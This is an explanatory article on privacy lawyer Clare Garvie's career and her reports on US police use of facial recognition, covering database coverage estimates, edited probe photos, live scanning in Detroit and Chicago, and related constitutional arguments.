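# Clare Garvie: Her Career and Her Work on Police Facial Recognition

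## Who is Clare Garvie, and what posts has she held?

Clare Garvie is an American privacy lawyer who has spent most of her career documenting how police in the United States use facial recognition, software that turns an image of a face into a numerical template and compares it with other templates. She is now Deputy Director of Technology Law & Policy at the Policing Project, an organization at New York University School of Law. She is known mainly for four reports she led or co-wrote for the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law (the Center): *The Perpetual Line-Up* in 2016, *Garbage In, Garbage Out* and *America Under Watch* in 2019, and *A Forensic Without the Science* in 2022. Between Georgetown and NYU, she trained criminal defense lawyers and then worked for a federal board that reviews counterterrorism programs. Her Policing Project staff profile, *Clare Garvie*, describes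 her subject more broadly as the effect of emerging technologies on civil and due process rights. She has also testified before federal and state bodies and worked on privacy legislation with members of both parties.

### From the laws of war to police databases

Garvie studied political science and human rights (later biographies add psychology) at Barnard College in New York, graduating in 2009. She then spent three years with the International Center for Transitional Justice, a human rights organization. Wisconsin Public Radio's short online biography, *Clare Garvie*, lists her field there as human rights and international criminal law.

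In *Clare Garvie (L’15)* (2016), an interview with her law school, Georgetown Law, Garvie described her early research interest as the intersection, "or lack of intersection," between military technology and humanitarian law, the rules that govern armed conflict. She said most of those rules date from the 1800s, and she wanted to understand how technology had taken military capabilities beyond their scope.

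Garvie explained the change by describing people she worked with, and she did not mention a moment when she gave that subject up. In her final year at Georgetown Law, she was a research assistant to Professor Laura Donohue, a faculty adviser to the Center, who recommended that she apply there. Garvie had also taken the school's Federal Legislation Clinic, where her team represented the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, one of the Center's coalition partners. She received her law degree in 2015 and joined the Center as its first fellow. Her old and new interests seem similar because each concerns a government capability that had outgrown the rules for it, but Garvie did not make that comparison in the interview.

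She acknowledged that she came to the technical side with little preparation, and she regretted not taking more of the school's privacy and technology courses. She missed the practicum on privacy legislation that her future boss taught jointly with students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

### The Center and her collaborators

That boss was Alvaro Bedoya, who founded the Center in 2014 as a think tank inside Georgetown Law. It studies privacy and surveillance, particularly how they affect people of different races and social classes. Bedoya had already worked on commercial uses of facial recognition and on technology legislation in Congress, and reporters and advocacy groups asked him about the technology. According to Garvie, he and his staff realized that they knew a good deal about the FBI's use of it but almost nothing about its use by state and local police, so they decided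 to find out.

The project took more than a year of staff work and became Garvie's full-time job. The Center hired her as an associate in September 2016, a month before *The Perpetual Line-Up* came out with her as first author. Her co-authors were Bedoya and Jonathan Frankle, the Center's staff technologist, whom she credited with the expertise she lacked. Bedoya later left to join the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency; the Senate confirmed him as a member in May 2022.

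By May 2019 Garvie was a senior associate at the Center, and Laura Moy, a Georgetown professor, was its executive director. The two wrote *America Under Watch*, according to Georgetown Law's *Clare Garvie (L’15) of the Center on Privacy & Technology Continues Groundbreaking Work*. Georgetown Law's faculty page, *Clare Garvie*, lists her as an adjunct professor of law and includes 2021 press coverage of the gunshot-detection system ShotSpotter and a wrongful-arrest lawsuit over facial recognition.

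### How a police search works

A police search starts with a probe photo, a picture of someone whose name officers do not know. It is often a still from a surveillance camera. The software measures features of the face, such as the distance between the eyes or the texture of the skin, and converts them into a template, which it compares with the templates of known people in a database. Police usually search mugshots, and in some states driver's license photos too. New York City's police use a gallery of arrest and parole photos, according to the department's policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026).

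The search normally returns a candidate list, a ranked set of possible matches. Garvie noted in 2016 that even if the right person is on the list, 40 or 50 innocent people could be on it too. Many departments told the Center that they regarded a match only as an investigative lead, meaning information to follow up but not enough by itself for an arrest.

Searching a database for an unknown face in this way is called identification, or one-to-many comparison. In verification, or one-to-one comparison, the software checks whether a person matches a single claimed identity, as when an airport camera compares a traveler with her passport photo.

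Real-time face surveillance continuously compares people who pass a camera with a list of faces. The Marshall Project (2025) reported that in New Orleans, residents and businesses had put up 200 such cameras on private property. The cameras sent video to Project NOLA, a nonprofit whose app alerted police when someone on a wanted list appeared. In 2022 the city council had limited police facial recognition to specific violent crimes and required oversight by trained examiners, but it wrote those rules on the assumption that the police would do the searching.

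### Defense lawyers and a federal board

In September 2022 Garvie joined the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) as Training and Resource Counsel in its Fourth Amendment Center (NACDL, 2022). The center, named after the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches and seizures, helps defense lawyers with cases that involve location tracking, government hacking, facial recognition and similar techniques. It assists with motions, hearings on whether to exclude evidence, appeals and oral argument, and it trains groups of defense lawyers around the country. Garvie provided training and technical assistance.

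Garvie no longer works at NACDL, although the biography on its website still lists her as "currently" serving as Training and Resource Counsel. She has changed jobs twice since holding that post.

Garvie next worked as an attorney advisor at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency that reviews whether counterterrorism programs take proper account of privacy and civil liberties. The president fills its five seats with the Senate's consent. According to PCLOB's *Board Staff*, each member has one lawyer as a personal counselor, while the attorney advisors serve the board as a whole.

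The Policing Project lists Garvie's PCLOB post without years. She must have started there after September 13, 2022, the date of the NACDL announcement, and before May 9, 2025, when PCLOB thanked her among the staff who had worked on a new report. She may have left PCLOB before the report was published. She held her present post at the Policing Project by 2026, but the project gives no starting date.

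### The airport report

The report was PCLOB's *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by the Transportation Security Administration* (2025). Garvie is one of more than a dozen people named in its acknowledgments, so its conclusions belong to the staff collectively and shouldn't be read as her own opinions. Still, it is the most substantial public work from her time in government in which PCLOB has named her.

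It appeared as a staff report, and Beth A. Williams was the only board member named at the front. Hendrix (2025) reported in *Watching the Watchers* that the Trump administration had terminated all three of the board's Democratic members earlier that year. With only one member left, the board probably could not have issued the findings in its own name.

In a six-year inquiry, the staff had examined how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, used facial recognition at its checkpoints. At most participating checkpoints, TSA verified travelers' identities by comparing each person's face with the photo on an identity document. At ten airports, it was also testing a one-to-many system for members of trusted traveler programs. The software compared each member's face with a gallery of the people expected at the airport that day.

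The one-to-one software wrongly accepted a mismatched traveler less than once in 100,000 times and wrongly rejected a genuine one less than once in 100, according to The Washington Times (2025). The one-to-many software had a false match rate of 3 in 1,000, at least 300 times as high. It missed between 7 and 440 of every 10,000 genuine matches in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests facial recognition algorithms. The staff concluded that a high-quality system could outperform trained humans at an airport, where the light and cameras are good and cooperative travelers look straight ahead. Shop security footage of a suspect has none of these advantages, so the finding does not apply to police searches.

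The staff judged the existing program's privacy risks to be "significantly mitigated," partly because travelers could opt out. They asked TSA to keep participation voluntary, test its officers as well as its software, publish the results, and set standards for accuracy across demographic groups. Other recommendations covered travelers' complaints and how long TSA keeps images, which is up to 24 hours in some cases. Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of Congressional push for TSA biometrics reform* quotes the recommendation that any expansion wait for a finding that its benefits outweigh the added risks to privacy and civil liberties.

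Readers mostly took from this what they had hoped to find. The Washington Times called it "a relatively clean bill of health" and reported Williams's surprise that TSA did not use the cameras to look for terrorism suspects. She asked the agency to study whether it could add watchlist data. That would be a considerable change, because TSA would then use the cameras to search for particular people as well as to confirm each traveler's identity.

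Civil liberties groups read the same report as support for their campaign. In The Record's *US surveillance watchdog says expanded use of facial recognition at airports should be voluntary*, Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union said the report showed "little — if any — evidence" that the technology made travel safer or more efficient. In *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA's Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary, Improve Transparency* (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, pointed to a failure of oversight. A directive from TSA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, required the department's chief privacy officer to review the program's compliance, but no such review had taken place, and it was unclear whether the directive was still in force.

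Both sides could find support in the report. Its favorable finding covered the voluntary document check TSA was running at the time, while critics were looking at the program's future. The day before the report came out, a bipartisan group of senators had introduced a bill to restrict the program. One sponsor, Jeff Merkley, said in a summary that TSA planned to expand to 430 airports and "eventually make it mandatory."

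It is also unclear how voluntary the program was in practice. In July 2025 the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful uses of AI, published *Comply to Fly?*, a study based on hundreds of travelers' accounts. According to a summary by the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA’s Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), 99% of those travelers had received no spoken notice that they could opt out, and half did not report seeing a sign. The sample was not random. According to the study, the group had asked travelers to submit scorecards and had run a social media campaign about the right to refuse. People who respond to such requests are probably more critical than the average passenger, so 99% should not be read as a national rate. Even so, such a high figure suggests that staff did not routinely tell travelers they had a choice.

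### The Policing Project

The Policing Project drafts model laws, brings lawsuits, files briefs and audits police technology. Garvie ranks second on its technology team, under Max Isaacs, the Director of Technology Law & Policy. The organization's *our team* lists them both. Isaacs previously staffed the independent AI ethics board of Axon, the police equipment company, and worked on an audit of Baltimore's aerial surveillance program.

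The team publishes much of its work on AI through the Policing Project's *AI Policy Hub*, a collection of guidance for lawmakers and police agencies. It includes explainers on how police and emergency dispatchers use AI, a report on AI in prosecution written with a Vanderbilt University project, and an argument that new federal AI policy leaves states free to regulate their own police. The Policing Project also offers a model statute, under the heading *Governing AI*, that would make police use of AI more visible to the public and to criminal defendants.

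The most ambitious item is the Policing Project's *AI Governance Framework* (2025), a 15-section draft that the project calls its "beta" version. It covers only AI capabilities that affect people's rights or safety. A state regulator would have to approve each covered system before police deployed it, after an assessment of its benefits and risks, and a human would have to meaningfully oversee its use. Agencies would publish their policies, report on results and submit to internal and outside audits. Prosecutors and investigators would have to tell defense counsel when they had used a covered system. Other provisions address warrants and algorithmic bias, and some are meant to encourage innovation, including pilot programs and regulatory sandboxes, which let developers test a product under supervision. The project circulated the draft among police leaders, technology companies and civil liberties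 advocates and expects to revise it substantially.

The Policing Project takes the same approach to DNA technology, supporting its use with conditions. Its *New Reports Call for Urgent Guardrails on Emerging DNA Technologies* (2026) introduced a study of genetic genealogy, in which investigators compare crime-scene DNA with profiles in public family-history databases. The technique has helped solve more than 1,000 US cases, and only two states have comprehensive laws on it. The project would allow it only for violent crimes, missing persons and unidentified remains, and would require a conventional DNA test before any arrest.

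The public record does not show how much of this is Garvie's work. The framework names no individual authors, and Isaacs spoke for the project when the DNA reports came out. The Policing Project's *Recent Announcements*, which run through 2025 and into 2026, include opinion articles by her colleagues Barry Friedman and Anita Yandle but nothing under Garvie's name. Her job there is not enough reason to attribute the framework's positions to her. Her own views on facial recognition are on record in the reports and testimony she signed before she joined the project.

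## What did The Perpetual Line-Up find in 2016?

In May 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that an FBI unit could search, or ask others to search, 411.9 million photos, including driver's license photos from 16 states. Many state and local systems were older, and police used them more aggressively, but nobody had compiled a national overview of them. Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle set out to provide one in *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016).

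### How the Center gathered its evidence

Garvie led the Center's effort to request public records from 106 state and local agencies. The Center chose the 50 largest forces in the country, plus agencies that news stories, company announcements or other public sources had linked to facial recognition. It asked each agency for policies, manuals, audits, contracts, training materials and agreements with other agencies.

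Ninety agencies replied substantively and 15 never answered. New York City's police refused outright. The Los Angeles police, who had publicized facial recognition projects for ten years, said they had "no records responsive" to the request. Garvie and colleagues counted more than 15,000 pages of replies. Georgetown Law's press release, *Half of All American Adults are in a Police Face Recognition Database* (2016), reported that over 17,000 pages were posted online.

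The Perpetual Line-Up found 52 agencies that were using facial recognition or had previously used or acquired it. Eight of them had since given it up. The Center had picked agencies that were large or already associated with the technology, so the 52 are not a random sample, and percentages based on them don't apply to American police in general.

The team also held more than a dozen phone interviews with agency officials, spoke with researchers and with engineers at two leading companies, and visited the Michigan State Police and the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office in Florida. It surveyed the relevant laws of all 50 states. It then graded 25 state and local agencies, and the FBI, on seven points: whose photos they searched, real-time scanning, the legal standard for a search, free speech, accuracy, transparency and audits. Agencies could correct their profiles before publication. If an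 agency sent no audit records and did not expressly refuse to, the team assumed that it did no audits, so a careless records office could lower a department's grade.

### Where the figure of 117 million comes from

The best-known finding of The Perpetual Line-Up is that police facial recognition networks included over 117 million American adults, about one in two. The authors identified 26 states where police or the FBI could run or request searches of driver's license and ID photos, using their own records, GAO's list of 16 states and earlier newspaper surveys that they could verify. Federal highway statistics for 2014 showed 119.4 million licensed drivers in those states. About 117.7 million of them were adults, or 48% of the country's 245.3 million adults that year. Including four more states that newspapers had named but the authors could not confirm would have raised the total to 129.3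 million, or 53%.

A person was therefore "in a network" if they held a license in a state where at least one law enforcement agency could search the license photos or have them searched. There was no single national database. The figure does not measure how many of these people's photos had ever appeared on a candidate list, and people could be counted even if their local police had no access. Arkansas drivers were counted because the FBI could request searches of their photos, although the Arkansas State Police said it did not use facial recognition. In Nebraska, the State Patrol allowed four analysts to run searches, and only for identity theft, while police in Lincoln could search the same photos for criminal investigations generally.

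In other respects the count was too low. It left out people who had a state ID card but no license, and people in the other 24 states whose mug shots were in a police system.

The number became less precise as others repeated it. Georgetown Law's later summary page, *The Perpetual Line-Up*, gives it as "more than half" of adults, which is true only if the four unconfirmed states are included. A speaker at a later House Oversight Committee hearing attributed the figure to photo-sharing agreements between the FBI and 18 states. The 16 states that gave the FBI access in 2016 had about 64 million drivers, closer to a quarter of the adult population. The rest of the total came from states where other agencies had access.

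The Perpetual Line-Up estimated that at least one in four state and local police departments could use facial recognition. But that count, 3,947 of 15,388 agencies, included those that would first have had to request access, complete training or sign an agreement. Pennsylvania's system, for example, was open to all 1,020 agencies in the state, but only about 500 used it.

### What police were doing

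The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office launched its system in 2001, and by 2016 it may have been the most heavily used in the country. Users from 242 local, state and federal agencies ran about 8,000 searches a month, roughly twice as many as the FBI's unit averaged. They could search 22 million Florida license and ID photos and more than 11 million mug shots and other police photos. They did not need reasonable suspicion to run a search, the standard an officer must meet to stop someone briefly on the street. The office's procedures encouraged deputies to use biometric identification "whenever practical."

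According to those procedures, all searches were also logged and subject to audit. Palm Beach County, whose deputies used the system, told the Center that Pinellas handled the audits. Sheriff Bob Gualtieri acknowledged in an interview that his office did not do them: "We don't police our users." Bob Dillinger, the county's public defender, said that in almost 15 years his office had never received facial recognition information as Brady material, the evidence favorable to a defendant that prosecutors must disclose.

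Gualtieri defended searches of license photos by arguing that people choose to get a license. "Driving is a privilege," he said. Garvie and her colleagues replied that people in rural states may hardly feel they have a choice, and that most drivers would be surprised to learn they had volunteered for thousands of criminal searches a year.

Few of the other agencies had stricter rules. Of the 52, only 13 clearly required any suspicion of the particular person before a search, and none required a warrant. Four had made their policies public: Honolulu, Seattle, the Michigan State Police and the San Diego Association of Governments, a regional body. Nine said they logged searches and audited them for misuse, but only Michigan sent records showing that it had carried out its audits. One agency, Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation, expressly barred surveillance of people for their political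 or religious activity, with a potentially broad exception for surveillance that "furthers an official law enforcement activity."

The Perpetual Line-Up found that no state had comprehensively regulated police facial recognition. Five had restricted narrow uses of it, such as searches of body-camera recordings. By comparison, 17 states had laws on police location tracking and 13 had laws on police drones.

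San Diego's experience suggests that openness can help the police as well as the public. Victor Manuel Torres, a civil rights lawyer there, had been receiving about one complaint a day from people officers had photographed without explanation. He said the complaints virtually stopped after the region published its policy in 2015. This is one lawyer's recollection, but the report has little other evidence about what a written policy changes.

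The evidence on real-time face surveillance was more preliminary. The Perpetual Line-Up named five major departments that had claimed to use it, bought equipment for it or expressed written interest in buying it. Only Los Angeles openly claimed to be scanning crowds. The agency serving the Seattle region, also among the five, had asked vendors for live scanning, but the Seattle police manual prohibited it at the time.

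No state published success rates, so no one could say how well ordinary searches worked. The FBI's unit searched state license and mug shot databases 36,420 times between August 2011 and December 2015, and only 210 of those searches, or 0.6%, produced likely candidates. It is unknown how many of the 210 led to an identification.

### Three levels of risk

The Perpetual Line-Up nevertheless described the benefits of facial recognition as real and its use by police as "inevitable," and stated that the report "does not aim to stop it." One example of the benefits was the case of Neil Stammer, a fugitive wanted for child abuse and kidnapping. A State Department official found him after 14 years by running FBI wanted posters through a passport-fraud database.

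The Perpetual Line-Up recommended different rules for different uses of facial recognition. It sorted searches into three levels of risk based on five factors: whether the search targets a suspect or everyone who walks past, whether the database holds mostly arrested people or the general public, whether the person can tell that a search is happening, whether the search locates someone now or investigates a past event, and whether it resembles an established practice such as fingerprinting. The paper proposed a legal standard for each level. The strictest rules relied on probable cause, the evidence police need for an arrest or a search warrant.

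| Use | Risk | Proposed standard |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a person lawfully stopped against mug shots | Moderate | Reasonable suspicion of a crime |
| Searching mug shots for a suspect caught on camera | Moderate | Reasonable suspicion of a felony |
| Searching driver's license photos | High | Approval by the state legislature, then a court order based on probable cause, for serious crimes |
| Scanning passers-by in real time | Very high | A court order based on probable cause, in a life-threatening emergency, for set places and a limited time, after other methods fail |

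The Perpetual Line-Up rated the risk of a search partly by the database used. A roadside check was a moderate risk if the officer searched mug shots and a high risk if she searched the license photos of every driver in the state. The report made this distinction because the FBI had built its fingerprint and DNA databases mainly from arrests and criminal investigations, whereas about 80% of the photos its facial recognition unit could search came from noncriminal sources such as licenses and visa applications. The report also found that agencies with riskier systems tended to have weaker rules. Ten of the 29 agencies that searched mug shots required suspicion of the individual, compared with three of the 24, including the FBI, that searched license photos.

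The Perpetual Line-Up included a model law for Congress or a state legislature that borrowed from the Wiretap Act of 1968, which confines wiretaps to investigations of listed offenses. Police would have to purge their mug shot databases every six months of people who were not charged or not convicted. Courts would exclude evidence from unlawful searches, and people could sue over them. Agencies would report their searches every year, audit them, and test their systems for accuracy and bias. Searches to identify missing children, crime victims or people under arrest would not need a court order.

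The drafting notes in *The Perpetual Line-Up* also gave lawmakers substitute wording in case they preferred to ban license-photo searches or real-time scanning altogether, though the report did not recommend banning either.

A second template, a model policy for police departments, was stricter than the law in some respects. It allowed searches of mug shots only and excluded live video. Trained examiners would run investigative searches, have a colleague review their conclusions, and give the investigator no more than two images as leads. The policy drew largely on rules that departments such as Michigan's and San Diego's already followed, which made it harder to dismiss as unworkable. The Perpetual Line-Up also asked police to stop searching license photos until legislatures had voted on the practice, a much narrower pause than the one Garvie later supported.

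An obvious objection was that such rules would slow the police down in an emergency. Bombs had gone off in New York and New Jersey a month before publication, and the press had reported that investigators used facial recognition to look for the suspect. The Perpetual Line-Up answered that its proposed law would let police search first in an emergency and apply for a court order within 12 hours. It added that it was unclear whether the technology had helped in that case. Newsday had reported that the camera images were too grainy or did not show the man's face at the right angle.

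### The argument about race

The Perpetual Line-Up argued that mistakes would fall most heavily on Black Americans, for two reasons. One was that police arrest Black people at disproportionate rates, so mug shot databases probably contain a disproportionate number of them. In Minnesota in 2014, Black residents were 5.4% of the population and 24.5% of those arrested. The authors inferred the makeup of the databases from arrest figures like these and did not measure it directly, but the inference is strong.

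The other reason was that the software might work less well on Black faces, though the evidence for this was thin. It came mainly from a 2012 study, co-written by an FBI expert, that tested three commercial algorithms on Pinellas County mug shots. All three were 5% to 10% less accurate on Black people than on white people. In one instance, an algorithm failed to identify 11% of white subjects and 19% of Black subjects.

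These failures were misses, in which the software did not find a person who was in the database. A miss alone does not implicate anyone, but Garvie and colleagues linked misses to wrongful suspicion. They pointed out that many systems return a set number of candidates, however poor the resemblance, so when the right person drops down the list, innocent people move up. This is plausible, but the error rates they cited do not measure how often it happened or how often police then pursued the wrong person.

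The Perpetual Line-Up found little other research on racial bias in facial recognition. A 2011 study had compared results for East Asian and white faces, but not Black ones. NIST had tested for racial bias only once, and engineers at the two companies interviewed for the report could not point to any such tests of their own. The report did not grade agencies on racial bias because too little information was available. Seattle's police were assuring the public that their software "does not see race," but the available research did not support that claim.

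The Perpetual Line-Up found that human review was a weak safeguard. In a study of Australian passport staff, reviewers with limited training made the wrong decision about half the time, no better than college students, while specially trained examiners did about 20% better. In its records, the Center found only eight systems in which designated staff screened the results before officers saw them. People also tend to recognize faces of their own race more easily, so a reviewer could add to the bias.

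Using license photos instead of mug shots would have made the databases more representative, but it would also have exposed millions of people with no arrest record to police searches. The authors admitted they had no easy answer to this.

### How Congress, the FBI and industry responded

On the day the report came out, The Intercept's article *Study* described a letter in which more than 50 civil liberties groups asked the Justice Department to investigate police use of facial recognition. The groups had received advance copies of the report. Senator Al Franken, a Democrat, and Representative Jason Chaffetz, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, both said the technology was useful against crime and needed oversight.

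Chaffetz's committee held a hearing on March 22, 2017, at which Bedoya testified for the Center. The first takeaway in the House Oversight Committee's official summary, *Committee to Review Law Enforcement's Policies on Facial Recognition Technology* (2017), is an estimate that about half of adults were in a facial recognition database. Members of both parties objected to searches of license photos, according to *FBI facial recognition in spotlight at House Oversight hearing*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Paul Mitchell, a Michigan Republican, called the searches "appalling," and Gerald Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, told the FBI it was on "very shaky legal ground."

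Biometric Update's *Committee reviews U.S. law enforcement's use of facial recognition technology* reported that the FBI's witness, Kimberly Del Greco, said audits were critical to catching users who broke the rules. GAO had found the year before that the FBI had not audited its facial recognition searches. The bureau and the Justice Department still disagreed with three of GAO's recommendations and had not fully carried out the others.

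Georgetown Law credits the report with prompting that hearing. Chaffetz had already written to the FBI about facial recognition before the report appeared, however, and GAO's findings gave Congress a reason of its own to ask questions. The school lists three other effects:

- A Maryland legislator introduced a bill based on the model law.
- The American Civil Liberties Union used the research in a successful campaign to end Vermont's use of facial recognition on license photos.
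- NIST added regular tests for demographic bias, as the authors had recommended.

This is the Center's own account of its influence, and the Center does not say that the Maryland bill passed. The Vermont claim fits the finding in The Perpetual Line-Up that the FBI had been able to obtain searches of 1.8 million Vermont photos, even though state law barred the motor vehicle department from using biometric identifiers.

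After NIST published new test results in December 2019, the International Biometrics + Identity Association, a trade group, accused "privacy activists" in general of misleading people about facial recognition's accuracy "in their zeal to ban a technology," as quoted in Biometric Update's *Biometrics group comes out swinging after NIST face-scan report*. The charge does not fit *The Perpetual Line-Up*, which proposed rules for police searches and asked NIST to test the software more often.

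## What did her 2019 reports and testimony to Congress argue?

On May 16, 2019, the Center published two new reports on police facial recognition. Garvie's *Garbage In, Garbage Out* examined the pictures that police feed into their searches. *America Under Watch*, which she wrote with Laura Moy, examined cameras that could identify people as they walked past. Six days later, Garvie testified before the House Oversight Committee. In both reports and at the hearing, she called for a general moratorium, which *The Perpetual Line-Up* had not proposed. It would stop all police use of facial recognition until lawmakers had set rules for it.

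### Borrowed faces and sketches

The Center sued New York City's police after they refused its earlier records request. The lawsuit produced thousands of pages on the department's facial recognition work, including how its Facial Identification Section prepared probe photos.

In April 2017, a camera in a CVS drugstore recorded a man who appeared to be stealing beer. The picture was pixelated and showed only part of his face, and a facial recognition search returned no useful matches. A detective thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson. Georgetown Law recounted that detectives found good photos of Harrelson through Google, searched with one of them, and picked someone from the candidate list who they thought resembled the man in the footage. Officers later arrested a man for petit larceny.

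The substitution was flawed because the software ranked people by their likeness to Harrelson, not to the thief. The only link between the two men was one detective's impression that they looked alike. The section also used a photo of a New York Knicks player to search for a man wanted for an assault in Brooklyn.

More often, detectives edited the real photo. The records describe several techniques:

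- replacing an open mouth with closed lips, in one case taken from a Google search for "Black Male Model"
- pasting open eyes over closed ones
- copying the visible half of a face and flipping it to make the other half
- merging photos of two people who looked alike into one "virtual probe"
- painting in a missing cheek and chin with an image editor

Agencies in New York and elsewhere also used 3D modeling software, which turned a face toward the camera and filled the gaps partly from the measurements of an average face. Garvie pointed out that an algorithm can't distinguish original features from added ones. A photo might capture 60% of a suspect's face, she wrote, and the system could still report a match with 95% confidence. The example was hypothetical, but the reasoning is sound. She compared the practice to a fingerprint examiner drawing in the missing ridges of a print, which would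 be a scandal.

At least six police departments elsewhere allowed searches with sketches based on a witness's description. Garvie cited a 2013 experiment by Scott Klum and colleagues, who ran sketches through a commercial algorithm from the company Cognitec. For each sketch, the software returned the 200 closest faces from a database of 10,000, at most one of which was the right person. The right person was included in 4.1% of searches with forensic sketches and 6.7% with composites. A random pick of 200 faces would include the right person 2% of the time, so the software did only two to three times better than chance.

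NIST's results in 2014 were better but still poor. The most accurate algorithms left the right person out of the top 50 in 73% to 82% of searches, even though the artists had drawn the sketches while looking at the person's photo. A newer algorithm, particularly one built for sketches, might do better, and Garvie's recommendation allowed for that. New York's police had tried sketches and concluded that they "do not work." The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office also doubted sketches but still permitted them.

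Sergeant Jessica McRorie, quoted by Daily Sabah (2019), replied for the New York department that police had never arrested anyone "on the basis of a facial recognition match alone" and always needed further investigation to establish probable cause. Garvie answered with a case in which officers had texted a witness a single photo from a search and asked, "Is this the guy?" She told reporters in FOX 5 NY's *NYPD defends how it uses facial-recognition tech* that this had bypassed the lineup procedure. The witness's yes was the only confirmation before the arrest. A witness who sees one face, with a question that suggests the answer, is a weak check on the software, though the department's statement could still be true because police had the witness's answer as well as the match.

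In June, Police Commissioner James O'Neill defended the technology more broadly, arguing that it would be an injustice not to use a tool that generates leads, identifies missing people and clears the wrongly accused, according to Biometric Update's *NY Police Chief argues facial recognition improves safety without infringing rights*. Weiss (2019) reported his figures for 2018: 7,024 requests, 1,851 matches and 998 arrests. These figures suggest that detectives found the system useful, but they do not show how many of the people arrested were guilty or how many searches used an altered photo.

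Garvie could not answer those questions either. She acknowledged that many of the people arrested after questionable searches might have committed the crimes, and that nobody could easily count such searches. Department records from October 2011 to April 2017 listed 3,817 possible matches, 2,878 arrests and five misidentifications. She gave the last figure only in a note. It favors the police, but it can include only the mistakes they had noticed.

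She also worried about an FBI official's 2018 prediction that within two or three years the bureau would treat facial recognition as positive identification rather than just a lead. If police would not stop using the technology, Garvie wanted them at least to stop using celebrity photos and pasted features, set minimum standards for photo quality, have two analysts independently reach the same match, and give the defense the candidate list and every version of the probe photo.

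### Live scanning in Detroit and Chicago

*America Under Watch* (Garvie and Moy, 2019) examined real-time face surveillance, on which the 2016 evidence had been thin. Garvie and Moy had much better documents this time, especially for Detroit.

Detroit signed a three-year, $1,045,843 contract with the vendor DataWorks Plus in July 2017. The software was to screen at least 100 live video feeds at once against 500,000 mug shots. The feeds would come from Project Green Light, a program in which businesses and other sites install cameras that send video to police headquarters. When the Center on Privacy & Technology published its findings, more than 500 locations had joined, including 11 churches, eight schools and at least 15 clinics. Neither the project's website nor the agreements its partners signed mentioned facial recognition.

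The police had no written policy on the system for its first year. The policy they adopted in July 2018 barred searches based solely on people's religious, political or social views, but let the department connect the software to "any interface that performs live video," including drones and body cameras.

These documents show what Detroit bought and what its police were allowed to do, but Garvie and Moy wrote that it was unclear whether or when anyone had switched on live scanning. Police Chief James Craig, who had seen a draft, wrote a letter dated May 14 that Deadline Detroit printed in full. He said staff watched the video in real time but submitted a still image for facial recognition only if they reasonably suspected someone of a crime. He accused Garvie of "slanderous accusations of epic proportions" for implying that police spied on clinic patients. She and Moy had written that patients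 might feel their privacy invaded, not that officers had targeted them. Craig did not explain why the city had paid for live scanning or why its policy permitted it.

Garvie left Craig's denial out of her account to Congress. She told Representative Thomas Massie that Detroit "did not deny that they were using it," according to the hearing transcript, the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). That is hard to reconcile with Craig's letter of the previous week. Later in the hearing she was more careful, and said that the Center did not know how far Detroit had deployed the system. Rashida Tlaib, who represented part of the city, stated as fact that it was "now tracking our residents," which went further than Garvie and Moy's evidence.

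The records from Chicago were contradictory. In 2009 the city's police won a federal grant of $13.8 million for a transit security project that included facial recognition. In their final report on the grant, in 2013, they wrote that their software could already capture and match faces. The vendor, DataWorks Plus, later described a Chicago system that could draw on nearly 20,000 cameras and search about seven million mug shots, but this was in a bid for the Detroit contract, where it had a reason to make the system sound impressive. On November 10, 2016, the department told the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Illinois that it did not use facial recognition in real time. On the same day, DataWorks Plus signed an agreement to maintain the department's real-time software. The maintenance agreement is good evidence that Chicago had a working system, but the police could have kept it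 without using it.

Garvie and Moy also found three trials elsewhere. Orlando's police were testing Amazon software on eight cameras, and the Secret Service was running a trial around the White House. Both watch lists contained only employees who had volunteered. New York's transit authority was trying to identify drivers through their windshields on bridges and in tunnels, but the first phase reportedly failed to detect a single face.

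### The constitutional case

Garvie opened her testimony by saying that police can't secretly fingerprint a crowd from across the street, or walk through it demanding everyone's driver's license. With facial recognition, she said, they can identify each person remotely without anyone knowing. She argued that this new power threatened privacy, anonymous speech, equal protection and due process.

Her privacy argument relied on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's historical cell phone location records. Cameras that recognize faces could produce a similar record of someone's movements. The comparison is strong for a citywide network that follows people over time. But the Court called its decision narrow and said it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras. *Carpenter* offers much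 less protection against a single search with a photo from a shop camera. The Court had also remarked in *United States v. Dionisio* (1973) that no one can reasonably expect his face to be a mystery to the world.

Representative Justin Amash asked whether a warrant would solve the problem. Garvie said it would not protect bystanders, because a system has to scan everyone's face to find the one that police want. *United States v. Chatrie* raises a related question about collecting many people's data to find one suspect. That case concerns a challenge to a warrant for Google's location data on phones near a Virginia robbery, so it applies to face scanning only by analogy.

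To support a right to anonymity, Garvie cited two Supreme Court cases. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Court stopped a state from forcing a civil rights group to reveal its members, and in *Talley v. California* (1960), it struck down a ban on anonymous handbills. She later said in Document Journal's *Biometric surveillance is coming for you* (2020) that facial recognition is "at its core a tool for de-anonymization" and could deter people from protesting. Police agencies had raised the same concern in 2011, when a working group that included the FBI warned of "self-censorship and inhibition."

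Both of her precedents involved laws that penalized people for staying anonymous, whereas a camera films people who are already in public. Protesters who sued over scanning would also have to show a more specific harm than being deterred from speaking. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Court held that people could not challenge an Army surveillance program merely because its existence had that effect. Her argument would be strongest where police had identified particular people because they attended a protest.

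Garvie told the committee that the technology's mistakes would mostly affect Black Americans, and that police use "may not comport" with equal protection. Her caution was justified because, since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court has required proof that the government meant to discriminate, and unequal error rates alone do not prove intent.

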